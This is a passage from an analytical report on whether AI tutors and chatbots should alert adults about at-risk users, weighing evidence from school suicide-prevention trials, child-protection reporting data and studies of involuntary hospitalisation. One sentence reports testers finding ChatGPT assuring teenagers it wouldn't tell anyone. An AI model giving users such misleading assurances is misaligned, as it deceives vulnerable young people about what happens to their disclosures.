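K-Bench can't show how many of an AI tutor's alerts would be right, because that depends on the share of users who are at risk. Of its 200 simulated patients, 160 were at risk, whereas almost none of the pupils doing equations on a given evening will be.

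Distress may also be easier to detect in the simulated patients than in real people. Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated patients with 50 real users' conversations with a chatbot and found the language similar. But those conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covered only patients with no risk. It couldn't show whether a simulated suicidal patient hints, jokes or changes the subject as a real one would.

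Expert labels record clinicians' judgments of the text, and when the patient is simulated, there are no later events to check those judgments against. Someone could ask a real user the next day what they had meant. Varadarajan and colleagues found no clinical test of general chatbots that researchers had shown to predict safety or outcomes among real users at high risk.

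## Whether telling someone helps the person in distress

A correct alert helps Beth only if somebody reads it, reaches her and offers help that she accepts and that works. Researchers have followed teenagers through most of these steps, and very few of the teenagers reached treatment.

### How the losses multiply

The most useful figures come from SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe), a study of suicide prevention in schools. Of the 12,395 pupils who filled in a questionnaire at the start, 516 reported that they had attempted suicide or seriously considered it in the previous two weeks. According to *Twelve-month service use, suicidality and mental health problems of European adolescents* (Kaess, Schnyder and colleagues, 2020), staff immediately tried to contact these pupils to offer an interview with a mental health professional. They reached almost 80%, but only 194 of the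 516 (37.6%) attended. Few of those who refused did so because they already had help.

A year later, 362 of the 516 answered a second questionnaire. Of these, 136 had attended the interview, and the interviewers had referred 71 of them for further help. Only 18 of the 71, or 25%, had used a professional service.

Suppose an AI tutor correctly flags 100 pupils who are in danger. The middle four rates in this table come from SEYLE, and the first and last are assumptions.

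| Step | Share who get through | Pupils left |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguarding lead reads the alert in time | 90% (assumed) | 90 |
| Somebody reaches the pupil | 80% | 72 |
| The pupil agrees to see a professional | 47% | 34 |
| The professional refers the pupil for more help | 52% | 18 |
| The pupil uses the service | 25% | 4 |
| The service helps | 50% (assumed) | 2 |

Because the rates multiply, the school gains most by improving the weakest step. Doubling the number of pupils who use the service would double the final number, while having the safeguarding lead read every alert in time would raise it by only a ninth.

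The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only treatment as help, and some pupils may need nothing more than the interview. In Kaess's study, pupils who attended the interview were less suicidal and less depressed a year later than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier symptoms and use of services. The attenders had been slightly more depressed at the start, so the difference wasn't simply due to milder cases attending. But pupils who choose to attend may have more hope or a more supportive family. Suicidal thoughts also became less common among pupils who didn't attend.

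### Only one SEYLE programme reduced suicide attempts

SEYLE then randomly assigned schools to one of three programmes or to a control group, which got educational posters. The main analysis covered 11,110 pupils in 168 schools, with a median age of 15. In the first programme, school staff took the QPR gatekeeper training. In the second, professionals screened pupils for a wide range of problems and interviewed those who scored above a threshold. The third, Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM), taught pupils about mental health and how to cope with stress and crises, partly through role play.

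*Addressing Suicide and Mental Health Through Universal Childhood Intervention* reports that the programmes had made no difference to suicide attempts after three months, but that YAM had significantly reduced them after a year. In the YAM schools, 14 pupils (0.70%) reported a new attempt, compared with 34 (1.51%) in the control schools. Neither the staff training nor the screening had a significant effect.

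SEYLE wasn't designed to show why. One plausible reason is that the other two programmes depended on more steps. Trained teachers still had to notice the right pupils, and screened pupils had to accept an invitation from a stranger, whereas YAM reached every pupil in the class directly.

A smaller German study, *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program* (Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder, 2022), gives some reason to doubt that YAM pupils asked adults for help sooner. It covered workshops for 200 pupils and training for 150 staff at 12 schools. The trained staff had more conversations with pupils in need, but the pupils who attended workshops didn't seek help more often. YAM may have worked because pupils coped better by themselves or looked after one another. Sources of Strength, an American programme that works through pupils' friendships, also reduced self-reported suicide attempts in a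 trial at 22 schools, although an earlier trial had found no significant effect.

The psychiatrist David Brent pointed out to Reuters that SEYLE's analysis left out pupils who had recently attempted suicide. So nobody knows how well the programmes would work for the pupils at highest risk, who are the ones alerts are mainly for.

### Screening found pupils, but few entered treatment

The screening programme resembles an AI alert more closely than the other two, because it singles out individual pupils and sends an adult to talk to them. Lustig, Kaess and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of school-based screening on service use in adolescents at risk*, followed 1,314 pupils the programme had flagged. Of these, 535 came to the interview and 149 got a referral. Within a year, 53 of the 1,314 (4%) had received professional treatment, compared with 40 of 1,269 similar pupils (3%) in the control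 schools. That difference could be due to chance, and at the end of the year the screened pupils were just as likely to be at risk as those in the control schools.

Part of the explanation is that the screening was too broad. It flagged 62% of pupils, and spending more than five hours a day on screens was enough to qualify. Many of those flagged presumably needed no treatment. Lustig and colleagues also excluded pupils who were currently suicidal, because they had a separate emergency interview. The trial is therefore good evidence against flagging most of a school, but weaker evidence against alerting someone about an explicit statement.

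Reviews of screening also give it only limited support. Kaess and colleagues summarise earlier research in which a questionnaire followed by an interview found pupils nobody else had noticed, but they point out that much less is known about whether this gets pupils into treatment. In the Iranian pilot, fewer than half of the pupils who needed care reached the counselling centre. The US Preventive Services Task Force finds too little evidence to recommend suicide risk screening for adolescents, though it recommends screening 12- to 18-year-olds for depression.

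### Trained adults don't always start the conversation

Most trials of gatekeeper training measure the trainees instead of the people they are supposed to help. *Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 randomised trials. Training raised knowledge by 0.72 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement, but only 0.25 remained after more than five months. The initial figure may also be too high. When the researchers adjusted for possibly disappointing trials that were never published, it fell to 0.13, which is compatible with no effect.

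*Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that measured what teachers did at 84 schools in Yunfu, China. About half of more than 4,000 class teachers received eight training sessions that included role play, and the rest went on a waiting list.

| Over the following year | Trained teachers | Untrained teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils identified as at risk of suicide | 2,096 | 1,335 |
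| Share of these whom teachers talked to | 37% | 22% |
| Share whose parents or carers teachers talked to | 37% | 22% |
| Share whom teachers referred for professional help | 20% | 12% |

The trained teachers therefore referred roughly 420 pupils and the untrained teachers about 160. The teachers reported these numbers themselves, and those who had just taken the course knew what they were supposed to have done. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the pupils were better off.

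Even by their own account, the trained teachers never spoke to most of the pupils they thought were at risk of suicide. If an AI tutor told them about more pupils, they might not speak to those pupils either.

Who starts the conversation probably also matters. In an American trial of QPR with 342 staff from 32 schools, training made the most difference to adults who were already talking to pupils about distress, according to slides from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC, 2023). The slides also show that only 36% of pupils who had attempted suicide thought their family would want them to talk to an adult, compared with 53% of other pupils. If Beth already confides in her form tutor, the safeguarding lead might do better to ask that teacher to speak to her than to call her into an unfamiliar office.

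### Following up after a crisis

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from services that keep contacting people after a crisis. Barbara Stanley and colleagues studied 1,640 patients who came to emergency departments at American veterans' hospitals with suicidal thoughts or behaviour and did not need admission. At some hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and then telephoned at least twice. Over six months, 3% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at hospitals that gave usual care. The patients who received plans and calls were also more likely to attend outpatient treatment. The researchers did not randomise the hospitals, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

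The World Health Organization ran a randomised trial with 1,867 people who had attempted suicide, in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. Half had an hour-long information session, then up to nine calls or visits over 18 months. In that group, 0.2% died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who got usual care. That is a large difference for such a cheap service, and it may depend on how little follow-up patients otherwise received. Trials of phone calls and postcards in richer countries have had mixed results.

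In both studies a professional took the next step, so patients didn't have to find the energy to ring a stranger. The same evidence doesn't apply to a chatbot that displays a blank safety plan, because it leaves out the clinician and the calls. A school could copy the follow-up more easily. The safeguarding lead can arrange a second conversation with Beth for later that week before she leaves the first.

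The patients were mostly adults who had already reached a hospital, so they were very different from a thirteen-year-old who has typed one bleak sentence. But their experience suggests that an alert is more useful when the person who receives it already has a plan for the following weeks.

### Chatbots as a bridge to other people

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. About a third of the users had no professional or friend available at the time. A third feared people would judge them, and about a quarter didn't want to be a burden.

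After the conversation, 60% took what the researchers counted as a positive step: 22% tried a coping technique such as a breathing exercise, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. A little over a third therefore contacted another person. One user called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to ring their therapist in the morning.

None of the 53 users reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One user grew frustrated with the repeated suggestion and went to sleep. The experts thought a chatbot should prepare people to seek help, for example by going through who in their life might be supportive or practising what to say. Preparing someone this way is much closer to the fuller help inside the conversation than to giving a hotline number.

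The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbots caused any of this. Some users might have called their therapist anyway. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, relied on people's memories and saw no transcripts. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts. Half of the ten authors work at Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot.

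Other research gives less reason to expect that telling a chatbot will lead people to seek help from others. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* cites a review in which programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes towards it but, on average, not their behaviour. It also cites a 2026 study in which people's intention to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was largely unrelated to their intention to tell anyone else.

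Nobody has a good estimate of how often users follow a chatbot's referral. Companies can count taps on a helpline panel, but a tap doesn't show that the user spoke to anyone, and users may call from another phone without tapping.

There is just as little evidence about the people who receive alerts. The survey of MMGuardian parents asked about their immediate reactions, which can't show whether their children were better off later. The companies haven't published how many trusted contacts or parents get in touch after an alert. Ajmani's survey also gives reason to expect that some alerts would go to the wrong person, since 40% of the crises began with trouble in a relationship. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with, and he would have received the alert if they had named him as their trusted contact.

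Friends and relatives could at least learn how to respond. More than 9,000 people took a Dutch online gatekeeper course, and their knowledge and confidence rose, according to *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training*. But only about one in eight of them was a relative, friend or other informal helper. OpenAI could offer a similar course when a trusted contact accepts an invitation.

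### Two readings of the same evidence

Sceptics argue that schools and companies have adopted referral without showing that it prevents suicide. *Does gatekeeper training prevent suicide in young people?*, a bulletin from the Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen, notes that evaluations have focused on the gatekeepers and that the effect on young people's suicidal behaviour is less clear. In the SEYLE trial, neither staff training nor screening significantly reduced that behaviour.

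Supporters read the wider evidence more favourably. HEDCO Institute's *Effective approaches to suicide prevention in schools* concludes from a meta-analysis that educational programmes and gatekeeper training benefit both pupils and staff. Supporters also argue that trials are too small to detect prevented deaths, and a rough calculation supports this. If 5 in 100,000 pupils die by suicide each year, the expected number of deaths among SEYLE's 11,110 pupils is less than one a year. A trial would need about 940,000 pupils in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a programme that halved the death rate.

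That explains the lack of evidence on deaths, but attempts are far more common, and SEYLE was large enough to detect YAM's effect on them. With about 2,800 pupils in each group, however, it could easily have missed the effect of a programme that prevented a third of attempts. The staff training also differed from a correct alert, because the teachers first had to work out which pupils were in trouble. An alert would remove that difficulty but not the ones that come after it.

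Supporters also argue that a pupil who had nobody to talk to benefits when an alert leads a teacher to sit down with her, even if she would never have attempted suicide. This argument doesn't depend on a trial of a whole population. By itself, it justifies a quiet conversation at school but not a police visit, which can do harm.

### The study that would decide

A better trial would measure the effect of the alert separately from the software's other features. Every school would use the same AI tutor, which would detect signs of distress and direct pupils to help. In half the schools, chosen at random, it would also alert the safeguarding lead, who would speak to the pupil within a day and again a week later. Researchers would compare the flagged pupils in the two groups for a year, using questionnaires and hospital records. They couldn't rely on staff reports, because staff who receive alerts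 will hear about more suicide attempts.

If 5% of flagged pupils would attempt suicide within the year without an alert, and alerts prevented a third of those attempts, the trial would need about 2,250 flagged pupils in each group. It would need somewhat more than that because pupils at the same school tend to be similar. If the tutor flagged 4% of pupils, each group would need at least 56,000 pupils in total, which is feasible for a government already introducing such tutors.

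The trial would have to be limited to ambiguous remarks like Beth's, because no school could ethically withhold an alert about a pupil who says she will kill herself tonight. Evidence on those cases will have to come from careful records of who answered each alert, how quickly they reached the pupil and what happened to her afterwards.

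## What happens when too much is reported

American child protection provides the largest record of what happens when the law requires people to report their suspicions. Broader reporting duties have often led to more reports, but there is much less evidence that they have helped identify more abused children, and needless reports also cause harm. A reporting duty on AI companies could repeat this pattern on a larger scale, because software can produce reports far faster than teachers can.

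Education Week (1990) covered a study of the child abuse reporting laws that every state had adopted for professionals who work with children. Reports rose from 669,000 in 1976 to about 2 million in 1986. According to the study, the laws had clearly encouraged people to identify abuse, but overloaded agencies were finding it harder to help the families.

### What becomes of four million referrals

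*Child Maltreatment 2024*, which the federal Children's Bureau published in January 2026, compiles the states' figures. According to Child Welfare Monitor, a blog that opposes recent efforts to scale back child protection, the report shows that agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and accepted, or "screened in", 47.1% of them. They turned away the rest for reasons such as too little information or no allegation of abuse or neglect. That left 2,058,720 reports, and investigators found 532,228 children to be victims.

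One report can cover several children, so dividing the last figure by the one before it would be misleading. Outcomes for individual children are more informative.

| Outcome in 2024 | Share of children | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 15.8% | Investigators found enough evidence of maltreatment or, in some states, reason to suspect it |
| Unsubstantiated | 56.2% | Investigators did not find enough evidence |
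| Alternative response | 13.9% | The agency assessed the family and offered services, without deciding whether maltreatment had occurred |
| No alleged maltreatment | 11.8% | Mostly brothers and sisters whom nobody had made an allegation about |
| Other | 2.2% | |

Investigators substantiated maltreatment for about 22% of the children about whom they reached a decision either way. Only 296,738 of the 532,228 victims, or 56%, received any services.

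School staff made 21.1% of reports in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. AEI's *No, Teachers Shouldn't Decrease Referrals to Child Protective Services* defends teachers' reports but accepts that agencies verify fewer than one in ten of educators' concerns.

King and Scott (2014), in *Why Are Suspected Cases of Child Maltreatment Referred by Educators so often Unsubstantiated?*, examined 7,725 Canadian cases referred by professionals. Investigators left 45.3% of educators' referrals unsubstantiated, compared with 28.4% of those from other professionals. The educators' cases involved more emotional and behavioural problems in the child, but fewer risk factors in the parents, such as mental illness. This makes sense, because teachers see the child all day and may hardly know the parents. Some are probably reporting distress to an agency whose job is to investigate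 maltreatment. But the educators' cases were more likely to be chronic and to involve families already known to child protection, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them.

### Why an unsubstantiated report may be true

*Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) explains that a case is substantiated when the agency decides, on a "preponderance of evidence", that maltreatment more likely than not occurred. An investigator who thinks there is a 40% chance that a father hits his daughter should therefore leave the report unsubstantiated, although few people would call the report false.

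Evidence of abuse is also easy to lose. A bruise may fade before anyone arrives, a toddler can't describe what happened, and an older child may deny it to protect a parent. Child Welfare Monitor cites several studies in which a report predicted later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated report did. If so, the investigators' decision is a rather poor indicator of which children are in trouble.

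The number of victims a state records also depends on its rules. Maine finds 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey finds 1.2, but children in Maine are probably not thirteen times as likely to suffer abuse or neglect. New York recently began to require "a fair preponderance of the evidence" instead of "some credible evidence", which can lower the number of recorded victims without making any child safer.

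The true share of accurate reports is therefore probably higher than 22%. Most studies of reporting laws have the same weakness, because they use substantiation to judge whether reports are accurate.

### Wider duties and lower thresholds

*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho et al., 2017) compared states that require every adult to report suspected abuse with states that don't, using data on 204,414 children reported for suspected physical abuse in 2013. The two groups of states had similar rates of total and confirmed reports, although supporters of universal duties hope they will lead to more confirmed abuse. In states with a universal duty, members of the public made a larger share of the reports, and any given report was less likely to be confirmed. This drop was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for those from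 professionals.

By contrast, Palusci and Vandervort (2014), in *Universal reporting laws and child maltreatment report rates in large U.S. counties*, used data from 2000 and found more total and confirmed reports where every adult had to report. When they looked at each type of maltreatment separately, however, only confirmed neglect was higher, which is compatible with what Ho and colleagues found about physical abuse. Both studies compare states at a single point in time, so they can't separate the law's effect from that of other differences between states.

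The wording of a reporting law may also matter. Some states require a report when a person suspects abuse, and others only when the person believes it has happened. *Statutory threshold wording is associated with child maltreatment reporting* (2023) compared the two groups of states between 2010 and 2017. In "suspicion" states, the odds of a referral were 13% higher, but the odds of substantiation were 8% lower. These states could still find as many abused children, because a slightly smaller share of a larger number of reports can give the same total. The study also found slightly higher odds of substantiation in states where everyone has a duty to report, the reverse of Ho's result.

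Deborah Ausburn, a lawyer, argues in *Lower mandated reporting thresholds correlate to more reports, fewer substantiations* that the study put Georgia in the wrong group. Georgia's law uses both "believe" and "suspected": it requires "reasonable cause to believe that suspected child abuse has occurred".

Professionals don't agree on what terms like "reasonable suspicion" mean. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared paediatricians in Pennsylvania and Germany. Of the Americans, 68.5% said that "reasonable suspicion" required at least a 50% chance of abuse. Yet when they ranked the possible explanations for an injury, more than half were willing to report even if abuse ranked fourth or lower. These answers are inconsistent, because an explanation with at least a 50% chance can't rank fourth. German doctors, who have no legal duty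 to report, contradicted themselves in the same way. A programmer who has to turn "reasonable suspicion" into a software threshold won't find a number in the law or get a consistent one from doctors.

*Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024), from the research organisation Child Trends, looked at universal duties to report, compulsory training and rules that let mandated reporters stay anonymous. None of these policies was related to the overall likelihood that investigators would substantiate a report. In states with these policies, reports of neglect alone were less likely to be substantiated than other reports. Child Trends concludes that the policies don't help people detect neglect accurately. However, neglect is harder to establish than physical injury under any law.

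Ontario's introduction of full-day kindergarten offers a better comparison, because it gave teachers more time with young children. In *An Examination of Past Trends in School Reports to Child Welfare*, Fallon, Filippelli and colleagues studied investigations before and after the change. The rate of investigations that began with a school doubled among 4- and 5-year-olds. Substantiation and referrals to services did not increase, but the rate at which investigators noted concerns about how the child was functioning tripled. Teachers with more time to watch children seem to have noticed more who were struggling and reported them to an agency that had little to offer them.

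The best counterexample comes from lessons that teach children about sexual abuse. *Child abuse prevention education policies increase reports of child sexual abuse* (2022) found that, in American data from 2005 to 2019, state laws requiring these lessons were associated with a 22% rise in reports of sexual abuse from school staff. The margin of error runs from 1% to 48%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Reports were just as likely to be confirmed as before, so there was no sign that the additional ones were weaker.

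A likely reason for the difference is where the reports came from. The lessons teach children to recognise abuse and tell someone, so more of those reports may have started with a child's disclosure. In Ontario, the extra reports came from adults who had more time to observe children and worry about them. This suggests treating what a child says about abuse quite differently from what an adult or a piece of software infers from the child's mood.

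### What a report can do to a family

An investigation is frightening even when it ends well. A stranger comes to the house and questions the parents, and the child may believe she caused it. Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* describes children who feel shock, betrayal and helplessness, and parents who then avoid asking for help. In a survey of educators that AEI cites, 28.5% said the family's or pupil's relationship with the school got worse after a report, while 34.4%, the largest group, saw no change.

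A mistaken report can also separate a family. *Lyme Disease Misinterpreted as Child Abuse* cites an account of children who stayed in foster care for up to a year while agencies completed their investigations.

Poor families are especially exposed to over-reporting. According to Child Trends, every state's definition of maltreatment includes at least one factor related to income, so people routinely report the effects of poverty as neglect. A child who comes to school hungry may have a careless parent or one who has run out of money. Because families of colour are more likely to be poor, reports about poverty also lead to more investigations of them. Child Welfare Monitor rejects the broader claim that findings of neglect merely reflect poverty and racism, and regards it as an ideology that leaves children unprotected. Even if that claim is wrong, questioning parents who can't afford food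 doesn't help them feed their children.

A well-meant duty to report went badly wrong in Minnesota. In 1999 the state widened its definition of neglect to include exposing a child to domestic violence. Police officers who answered domestic violence calls then had to report the family, and referrals rose sharply. Many of the parents under suspicion were mothers whose partners had attacked them, as the National Academies recount, and the legislature quickly repealed the change. An AI assistant that reported every mention of violence at home could likewise put a woman under suspicion when she had only asked it for advice.

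### Arrests and hospital stays after software alerts

Software alerts have led to serious consequences. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends on a school account when they teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When asked about her plans for Thursday, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and the police arrested her that morning. Lurye reports that, according to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

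Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the product as intended, and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The software supplied a sentence without its context, and the law left the school little time to ask what the student had meant, a combination that might have done more harm than either would have alone.

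In Polk County, Florida, the danger was mostly to the pupils themselves. The school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation when someone poses a risk to themselves or others. Some of these pupils may have been close to suicide, and the alerts may have saved them. The figures don't include what the evaluations found or how the pupils were a year later, so they can't show how many of the hospitalisations were justified.

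### When doctors disagree about hospital

Better evidence on involuntary hospitalisation comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative or friend there often starts the process by calling a public hotline. If an official approves the request, the police take the person to an emergency department, where one physician can order a hospital stay of up to five days.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) compares the patients of strict physicians, who hospitalise more often, with those of lenient ones. Comparing hospitalised patients with those sent home would be unfair, because physicians hospitalise the sickest. The next free physician takes each case, so strict and lenient physicians on the same shift at the same hospital should see similar patients. The most lenient physicians hospitalised about 64% of their patients and the strictest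 about 93%. Any difference in the two groups' later outcomes should then come from the additional hospital stays.

The strict physicians hospitalised 29 percentage points more of their patients. Suppose that 0.29 percentage points more of their patients died by suicide or overdose. Dividing 0.29 by 29 gives 0.01, so hospitalisation would have raised the risk of such a death by 1 percentage point among patients whose hospital stay depended on which physician they saw. The researchers used many physicians and made more adjustments, but the idea is the same.

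The researchers found that, in borderline cases, hospitalisation increased deaths by suicide or overdose over three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. The share of patients charged with a violent crime rose by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Hospitalisation therefore nearly doubled both of the dangers it was supposed to reduce. Patients also earned less and used homeless shelters more, but there was no meaningful change in whether they took their medication or attended outpatient care. Someone who spends a week in hospital may lose their job without getting treatment that lasts.

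These findings apply only to patients whom some physicians would admit and others would not, so they don't show that hospitalization harms patients whom every physician would admit. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' summary in Liberty Street Economics, gives the share of evaluated patients about whom physicians would disagree as about 43%.

The critic Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky as Well as Irresponsible*, objects that the hospitalised patients may already have been sicker. The comparison of physicians was designed to remove that problem, and it does so if chance decides which physician each patient sees. His other objection, that deaths and violent charges are rare, is stronger. A difference of 0.29 percentage points is about three deaths in 1,000 patients, so a few more or fewer deaths could change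 the estimate considerably. The researchers concede that they studied only one county and had too few cases to tell which kinds of patients benefit from hospitalisation and which are harmed by it.

Other research gives no reason to assume that hospital is the safe choice. Emanuel and colleagues cite a Californian study that found no clear evidence that admission reduced suicide among people who came to emergency departments after self-harm. In another study, patients who felt that staff had coerced them into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards.

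Beth has no job or tenancy to lose, so the harm to her might be smaller or different. But her first remark would be a borderline case if it reached an emergency department. A company that sends the police to a user whose remarks are ambiguous can't rule out causing something worse than a wasted evening.

### How false alarms produce missed cases

A low threshold for reporting is safer only while someone has time to deal with every alert properly.

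Suppose the safeguarding lead at Beth's school can follow up ten alerts a week. On a strict setting, the software sends ten, five of which concern pupils in real trouble, and the lead reaches all five. The supplier then lowers the threshold to catch more cases. Now the software sends 50 alerts a week, and eight concern pupils in real trouble. If the lead picks her ten at random, she will reach between one and two of the eight on average, so the school helps fewer pupils even though the software detects more of those in trouble.

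She could do better by opening the most serious alerts first, if the software ranks them well. An explicit threat would then get attention on any setting. But a sentence like Beth's would be near the bottom of the list, below forty essays and song lyrics.

Alert fatigue makes this worse. People who see many false alarms come to expect more of them, so they read new alerts less carefully or leave them until later. This habit is reasonable for most alerts but disastrous for a few. At the rate Lawrence's officials found, someone who dismissed every Gaggle alert unread would have been right almost two times in three. Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help, because each may assume that the other has looked properly.

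Child protection agencies show some of the effects of too many reports, although their problem is more a shortage of time than fading attention. Agencies can cope by accepting fewer referrals, and the share they screened in fell from 57.6% in 2017 to 47.1% in 2024. In *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*, Vivrette (2025) attributes the recent growth in rejected referrals partly to more consistent screening, which may be an improvement. Child Welfare Monitor suspects that agencies have also become less willing to intervene. Either way, screeners have to make more of these decisions based on a phone call, and some of the calls they reject will be about children in danger.

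Too many reports can also leave investigations unfinished. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Protective Services in the District of Columbia* describes an alarming increase in incomplete investigations in 2024, when referrals were also rising. Staff shortages can have the same effect, so the additional referrals may not be the cause. But a staff shortage is an especially strong reason for a chatbot company not to send an agency thousands of doubtful reports.

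### What under-reporting costs

Reporting too little is also dangerous. NCJTC's *Child Abuse in the United States* cites the federal estimate that 1,770 children died from abuse and neglect in 2024. Many other cases never reach an agency. *Teachers' Reporting Attitude Scale for Child Sexual Abuse* cites an estimate, based on adults' accounts of their childhoods, that child sexual abuse is 30 times as common as official reports suggest.

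Teachers report some cases that would otherwise go unreported. *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic* (Benson, Fitzpatrick and Bondurant, 2025) found this in two ways, using 14 years of American records. The first method compared children born just before and just after the birthday cut-off for starting school, who are almost the same age, though only one group spends the year with teachers. The second used the dates on which schools open and close for the summer.

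This fits with the Ontario study better than it first appears to. A child who gets a teacher for the first time gains an adult outside the family who might notice a bruise, while a child who moves from half-day to full-day kindergarten already had such an adult. For the same reason, an AI tutor might add little for a pupil whose teachers see her every day, but much more for one who studies at home.

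Education Week's *Child Abuse Cases Got More Severe During COVID-19* (2021) covers a study that compared reports to one county's social services with medical evaluations at its child abuse clinic. Cases became more severe while schools were closed during the pandemic, and losing contact with teachers and other school staff left the biggest gap in the safety net. Parents were also under unusual stress, so the abuse itself may have worsened as well as taking longer to come to light.

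Making it harder to report also has risks. Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous reports to their hotlines shortly before the 2024 fiscal year, and referrals then fell by about 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas. Supporters of such bans regard anonymous reports as frivolous, while Child Welfare Monitor points to research suggesting that they save lives. The drop in referrals doesn't show who is right, because the totals don't separate malicious reports from sincere ones.

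The balance depends on what the reporter knows and what the report leads to. For every child whom investigators found to be a victim in 2024, there were between three and four others whose cases they did not substantiate. That ratio is acceptable when the alternative is that a beating continues, and some of the other children will have been in danger too. It is much worse when the concern is a low mood or a missing coat, which a teacher or a welfare fund could deal with without an investigation. The AFT (2025), an American teachers' union, argues for "mandated support" in place of reporting. That goes too far for a child who says her father hits her, since support from the school may not stop him. It is about right for Beth's first remark, because she needs someone to ask what she meant, and a child protection hotline is poorly suited to that.

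## Whether people stop talking when they may be reported

Reporting rules can also change what people say. If Beth knows that her AI tutor may report a bleak remark to the safeguarding lead, she may decide not to type it, and the tutor would then have one less sign of her distress.

### How a more sensitive rule can find fewer pupils

Suppose 100 pupils with suicidal thoughts use a school's AI tutor, and 50 of them write something that hints at those thoughts. At first the tutor alerts staff only to fairly explicit remarks, which covers 60% of the 50. The school then lowers the threshold so that the tutor would flag 90% of the 50, and tells pupils about the change.

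| | Old rule | New rule, nobody deterred | New rule, 20 pupils deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who write something | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Share of these whom the tutor flags | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Pupils flagged | 30 | 45 | 27 |

The new rule finds more pupils only if more than two-thirds of those who used to write something still do, because 60% divided by 90% is two-thirds. The 20 who stop writing lose the chance of an alert, as well as the kind reply and helpline number the tutor could have given them under the old rule.

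A reporting rule can only put off people who know about it, so a school could avoid discouraging pupils by not mentioning the rule, but only until the first pupil was called into an office and told her friends why. Common Sense Media's testers found ChatGPT assuring teenagers that it wouldn't tell anyone. That assurance may lead to more disclosures for a while, but it gives teenagers good reason to distrust ChatGPT later.

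Some pupils may say more if they know they might be reported. A girl who can't face speaking to a teacher might type a remark into the tutor because she hopes a teacher will see it.

### What teenagers tell doctors

The most useful experiment comes from medicine. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford, Millstein and colleagues, 1997) describes a study of 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California. Each pupil heard a randomly chosen recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention confidentiality. Pupils then said in an anonymous questionnaire how they would behave with that doctor.

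Among pupils who heard a doctor promise confidentiality, either complete or with exceptions, 46.5% were willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. They were also more willing to seek care in future (67% against 53%). Pupils were more willing to return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality (72%) than to one who promised it with exceptions (62%).

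Admitting the exceptions therefore seems to have made some teenagers less willing to return. But 62% would still return, compared with 53% for a doctor who never raised the subject. That gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that saying nothing is the best way to keep teenagers talking.

The fall from 46.5% to 39% is about a sixth. If disclosures to the tutor fell by the same proportion, the tutor in the example would still find about 38 pupils under the new rule, compared with 30 under the old one. The lower threshold would still help, but by less. However, a tutor that announces it will tell the school is more off-putting than a doctor who doesn't mention confidentiality, so the real fall could be larger. Pupils in the trial were also predicting how they would behave with a doctor they had only heard on tape.

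The subject and the setting probably matter too. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed high school pupils. Of those with a regular source of care, 86% would see their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would do so about pregnancy, AIDS or drug use if they wanted to keep it private. And 68% had concerns about privacy at a school health centre, the closest of these services to Beth's tutor.

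*A Matter of Trust*, an article on confidentiality in the treatment of young people with mental disorders, summarises later research with similar findings. Teenagers who fear that a doctor will tell their parents are more reluctant to seek care, and some go without it. They tend to know that confidentiality has limits, but not which subjects a doctor may raise with their parents. Much of this research is about sex, contraception and drugs, for which a teenager may expect punishment. Teenagers' fear of how a parent would react to suicidal thoughts could be weaker or stronger than their fear about these subjects.

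### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

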